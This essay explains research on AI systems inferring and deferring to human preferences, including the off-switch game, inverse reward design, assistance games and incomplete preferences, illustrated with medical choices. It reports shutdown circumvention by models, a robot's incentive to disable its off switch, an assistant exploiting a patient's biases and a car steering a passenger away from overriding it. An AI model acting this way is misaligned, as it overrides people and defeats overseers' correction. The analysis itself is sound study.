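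Instructing the models to put the patient first helped somewhat. In cases about children where the caregiver pressed for worse care, for example by expressing fear or guilt, the instruction reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 40.1% to 32.4% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%, but Qwen 3 8B's only from 80.8% to 77.2%.

Restricting a system to advice protects less against influence than against the other errors, because advice works by changing what people think. The patient's right to refuse doesn't help much if the system has already changed her reasons for refusing. But good advice can also aim to influence, as when a doctor corrects a patient's exaggerated fear of an operation. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which influences are legitimate, and they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could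 do the same. A friend who helps the singer decide usually knows her well and will still be there if she regrets it, while a system that learns from her approval may have no other sign that its advice was bad.

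## How should a system act when unsure what someone wants?

What a system should do with an uncertain estimate of someone's preferences depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose doctors can give an unconscious patient a treatment or withhold it, and that wrongly withholding it is ten times as bad as wrongly giving it. Let *p* be the probability that she would refuse it. Withholding is a mistake if she would have accepted, so its expected cost is 10(1 − *p*). Giving the treatment is a mistake if she would have refused, so its expected cost is *p*. Withholding is the better choice only when

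10(1 − *p*) < *p*,

which simplifies to *p* > 10/11, or about 91%. If a predictor gives a 70% probability that she would refuse, withholding has an expected cost of 3 and giving the treatment has one of 0.7, so the doctors should treat her.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that wrongly withholding treatment is ten times as bad as giving unwanted treatment. In the example of S, the 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state, a predictor gave an 85% chance that she would refuse a feeding tube. With a ratio of ten, her doctors should keep the tube. With a ratio of five, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, and they should remove it. Doctors often have good reason to use a high ratio, because they can stop a treatment later but can't revive a patient who died without it. But someone who regards life in a permanent coma as worse than death may consider unwanted treatment the worse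 mistake. If she thinks it is twice as bad as wrongly withholding treatment, the threshold falls to one in three. The ratio is therefore one of the patient's values, and the system has to learn it or someone has to choose it for her.

A predictor's average accuracy doesn't show whether its prediction for a particular patient passes the threshold. The best program in the Swiss study was right about 70% of the time, but a predictor with that average might be right 95% of the time for 30 patients in 100 and 60% of the time for the other 70. Doctors could then act on its predictions of refusal for the 30, but only if the predictor can identify those patients and its stated confidence isn't too high. If it reports 95% confidence for a group of patients of whom only 80% would refuse, doctors who trust it will withhold treatment from the whole group, including the one in five who wanted it.

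### Letting the person decide

If the patient is conscious, a system can let her decide. Researchers study this option using an **assistance game**, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. While helping, the machine learns about this function from what the person does. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program typically observes first and then acts on its estimate, so it has no reason to check a plan with the person.

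*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple assistance game. A robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows what the action is worth to them, but the robot has only probabilities for what that value might be.

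Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the robot instead defers to a person who always judges rightly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the robot learns from the person's answer and loses nothing by asking.

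Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* is 40%. If the robot is more confident that the action is good, deferring stops paying at a lower error rate:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
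|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only if the person is right more often than the robot expects its own best guess to be.

The case for deference is therefore weakest when people's judgment is worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. Few people would object to that, but the same calculation applies to adults. A frightened patient who has an hour to choose between unfamiliar treatments might be wrong 45% of the time. Deferring to him would yield 1.5, so the system would do better on average by ignoring him.

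One reply is that the calculation leaves out the value of making one's own decisions. If deciding for himself is worth 1 to the patient, deferring yields 2.5 and is again the better choice. But the system would have to know how much he values deciding for himself, and it would still override him if it were confident enough.

For a robot whose beliefs about the action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of deferring over the best alternative as

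σ²*S* − |μ|*C*.

*S* measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and *C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person presses the switch at random, *S* is 0 and the robot can only lose by waiting. The calculations use a softmax model of human error, in which people rarely err when a lot is at stake. This may overstate the benefit of deference in grave decisions.

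### Confident systems

A common objection is that a system confident in its model will stop deferring. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain what the action is worth has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. This is a problem when the robot is wrong, and a wrong choice model can still make it very confident. In the simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, a program concluded with very high probability that a woman didn't care about her paper, when she was only putting it off. A system that made the same kind of error about a patient would treat her objection as her mistake, which would make the error hard to correct.

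Designers could make the system less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, beyond a point, this makes the robot defer more but reduces its value to the person, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They conclude that overconfident systems are hard to correct and underconfident ones are ineffective. They also note that their robot can learn about the person's preferences only from the off switch. If it had another source of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

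*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers when an assistant should defer to a person if each may see only part of the situation. If the assistant sees nothing that the person doesn't, it loses nothing by always deferring. Otherwise it may do better to act alone, and giving the person more information can even lead the assistant to defer less. A medical system that has processed thousands of trials would have a lot of information that its patient lacks, so explaining the options to her might not be enough to make deference the best policy.

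### Treating an instruction as evidence

People can tell a system in advance what they want, but their instructions may not suit the situation that arises. For example, if a woman with a chronic illness has refused in writing any treatment longer than sixty days, a system that follows her statement literally will refuse a seventy-day treatment that would extend her life by twenty years.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating a reward function that someone writes down as evidence of what they intended. Their program assumes that the designer chose it because it leads to good results in the environment she had in mind. If *R* is the reward function she intends, the probability that she writes down another function *W* is

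P(*W* | *R*) ∝ exp(β*V*).

Here *V* is the average intended reward a robot would collect by following *W* in her original environment, and β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. This is softmax choice with reward functions as the options. The program then uses Bayes' rule to infer the intended function from the written one.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer wrote the reward function for an environment that was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test environment was 5% lava, which she had not considered. Because the original environment contained no lava, her reward function would have worked equally well there whether she thought lava was terrible, harmless or wonderful, so the program can't infer from it how she values lava.

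This information isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and crossing it saves time worth 1. The average value of crossing is 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. The researchers' robot instead scores each plan by its worst result under the reward functions it treats as plausible. Crossing could be worth −9, so it goes round the lava.

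With this method, the robot crossed lava much less often than when it followed the written reward function literally. It avoided lava reliably when its sensors identified each kind of terrain. In a harder version, it received 50 raw measurements for each square, with no label for lava, but still avoided lava when the reward function used these measurements directly. Both methods did worse when the reward function relied on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and the target, which could mistake lava for the target.

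This caution also makes the robot avoid good things it has never seen. No treatment in the woman's medical record had ever threatened her speech, so a cautious system would avoid one that did. That seems wise, but the system would avoid a drug just as strongly if its only unfamiliar effect was vivid dreams. Some patients also have no safe option, unlike a robot that can usually walk round the lava. The singer with cancer of the larynx has never lived without her voice or with a high risk that her cancer will return, so a system that avoids unfamiliar outcomes can't choose between surgery and radiation.

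Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the program's uncertainty to choose follow-up questions will be important. In the woman's case, the system could ask whether she meant to rule out a treatment that would give her twenty more years. If she is unconscious, her family would have to judge what she meant.

### Advice that people may reject

A system that only advises can be less cautious, because people can reject bad suggestions. But they also reject good ones, so the system has to infer why. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) describes an assistant that infers a person's reward function and biases from their responses to its advice. In its model, people first choose the best option they can think of, then decide whether to switch to the assistant's suggestion. Both are softmax choices, meaning that people are more likely to pick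 an option the better it seems to them. A biased person may underrate a suggestion and reject it even though it would suit them.

In one test, simulated tourists planned a day trip from a list of 100 sights. About half refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. If a tourist rejects a museum a kilometre away, she may dislike museums or may only dislike changing her plans. The assistant could find out by suggesting a museum nearby. From the 18th interaction on, tourists with this assistant had better trips than those who planned alone or had a program that learned their preferences and then took over. The assistant also did better than versions that assumed every tourist had this bias or that none did.

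In another test, simulated managers decided how much of three products to make, and tended to be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand:

| Who made the decisions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Program that observed the manager, then took over | 165.6 |
| Manager with advice | 185.5 |
| Program that knew the manager's reward function | 187.6 |

Managers who received advice did almost as well as a program that already knew what they wanted. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the benefit of advice in the day-trip test to tourists' ability to ignore bad suggestions, which a program that had taken over would have carried out.

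However, these people were simulated, and they responded to advice in the way the assistant assumed. A real patient might reject a treatment because her son is getting married that month. The assistant would have to explain her choice using the preferences and biases on its list. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of someone's biases could exploit those biases. If it learned that a patient agrees to more when he is tired, it could wait until the evening to make its suggestion.

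Planning around a bias can help a person and still leave them with less control. *Artificial intelligence can offset human frailties, leading to better decisions*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes a simulated self-driving car whose passenger prefers vegetarian food to donuts. The car predicts that he will take the wheel if they pass a donut shop, so it chooses a slightly longer route, much as Beth did on foot. The passenger can still override the car, and it learns from him when he does. But by avoiding the shop, the car has also removed the situation in which he would have wanted to override it, possibly without his knowledge. If the car told him why it was taking the longer route, he could decide whether he wanted this kind of help.

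### A larger test with real people

Earlier assistance games usually had about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studied a much larger game, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the block-building computer game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, too many for the assistant to consider one by one, so a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then simulates the results of different actions and chooses one.

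The researchers had people build the same house alone and with different assistants, and rate each assistant's helpfulness out of 5. The average was 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for an assistant that learned by imitating a human helper, and 4.0 for an expert human. People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

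This shows that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but the situation was favourable. The person knew exactly what they wanted, the house resembled others that the assistant had learned from, and anyone could remove a misplaced block. A surgeon can't learn what a patient wants from this kind of correction, because the patient can't undo part of an operation.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, though this is still only a proposal. At present, developers often train models to produce single answers that people rate highly, which does little to encourage them to ask what the user means. In an assistance game, a model would be rewarded for completing the user's task by the end of the conversation, so asking a question first could increase its reward.

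### When the person can't rank the options

Assistance games usually assume that the person can rank any two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, from December 2025, argues that this assumption can make a reasonable person look unreliable and so weaken a system's reasons to defer to her.

Suppose that for the singer, surgery is better than radiation by 4 units in terms of survival, and radiation is better by 6 units in terms of music. If someone forces her to choose, she gives survival a weight of *w* and music a weight of 1 − *w*. She chooses surgery when

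4*w* > 6(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above 0.6. But she has no settled weight. One day *w* is 0.7 and she chooses surgery, and the next day it is 0.5 and she chooses radiation. Her views about survival and about music haven't changed, and she would never choose a treatment that was worse for both. Yet a program that assumes she has a single utility function has to explain her changing answers as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate, it has no reason to defer to her.

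Under the proposed remedy, people can say that they can't compare two options, and the system learns a separate utility function for each of their values. In one version, the system ranks one treatment above another only if the first is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. By this standard, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting alone or doing nothing.

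This is a good argument against forcing people to choose, as developers commonly do when they collect ratings to train language models. It gives weaker support to the claim that deference requires incomplete preferences, because a system that is uncertain enough can still defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. The guarantee is also limited, because if surgery is better for survival and radiation is better for music, booking surgery without asking may not be inferior either. The system needs a further rule, such as always asking when it can't rank the options.

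The case for representing uncertainty is stronger. A program that kept only its best estimate of a person's utility function never deferred in 1,000 simulations. The paper also shows that if asking has any downside, however small, a program with no uncertainty will never ask, even if the person is perfectly rational. It notes that these guarantees no longer hold if the person and the system have different beliefs about the facts, because they may then choose differently despite sharing the same values.

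The paper proposes a firmer rule for instructions to stop. The system should compare plans by obedience first, and consider its tasks only if the plans are equally obedient. A fixed bonus for obedience is less reliable. Suppose obeying an instruction to stop earns a bonus of 100 and each completed task is worth 4. A system with 30 tasks left would get 120 by finishing them, so it does better by disobeying. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. Such disobedience is a practical concern, and the paper cites experiments in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

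Designers could give a patient's refusal absolute priority, so that even a very confident system couldn't override her. The system would then have to follow a mistaken refusal too, such as one based on a misheard risk, though it could still explain the risk and ask again. Absolute priority works best for clear instructions. It works less well for avoiding risks, because a rule against ever risking a death would prevent a system from driving.

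### Asking, abstaining and showing the inferred values

Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. In the off-switch example, consulting a perfect judge gains 4 units when the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, but only 0.1 when it is 99% confident. A system can also choose questions that matter for the decision. To advise the woman about the treatment that adds six months and takes 90 days in hospital, it only needs to know whether she would accept fifteen days there for each extra month, not exactly how much she dislikes hospital. Her dislike of each day may change during a long stay, so the best question may be whether she would accept this treatment.

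Each question takes time and effort, and a patient who has to answer thirty may start agreeing without reading. A system that asks about everything can therefore make her answers less reliable. An unconscious patient can't answer at all, so someone has to ask her while she is well or ask her surrogate later.

A system can also abstain when its confidence is below the treatment threshold. The predictor that is confident about only 30 patients in 100 would then leave the other 70 families without help. Their doctors would still have to decide what to do, and would probably continue treatment, so abstaining in effect favours the default. Laidlaw and colleagues saw an extreme case when they first trained their Minecraft assistant with a standard algorithm. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing, which meant it made few mistakes but didn't help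 anyone.

Showing people their inferred values lets them correct a mistake before it affects a decision. If the system tells the woman that she would give up a month of life to avoid ten days in hospital, she may reply that sixteen days would be closer. With that correction, the system would advise her to accept the 90-day treatment instead of refusing it. Showing and correcting values is easier with an explicit utility function than with a language model that predicts her choices directly.

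Her approval would be weaker evidence than a correction. People can like a summary of their values that predicts their choices no better, and they are poor at picking which agent should choose for them. It may also help to show her what the numbers imply. "Ten days for a month" may sound about right to her until she learns that it means turning down six more months with her daughter.
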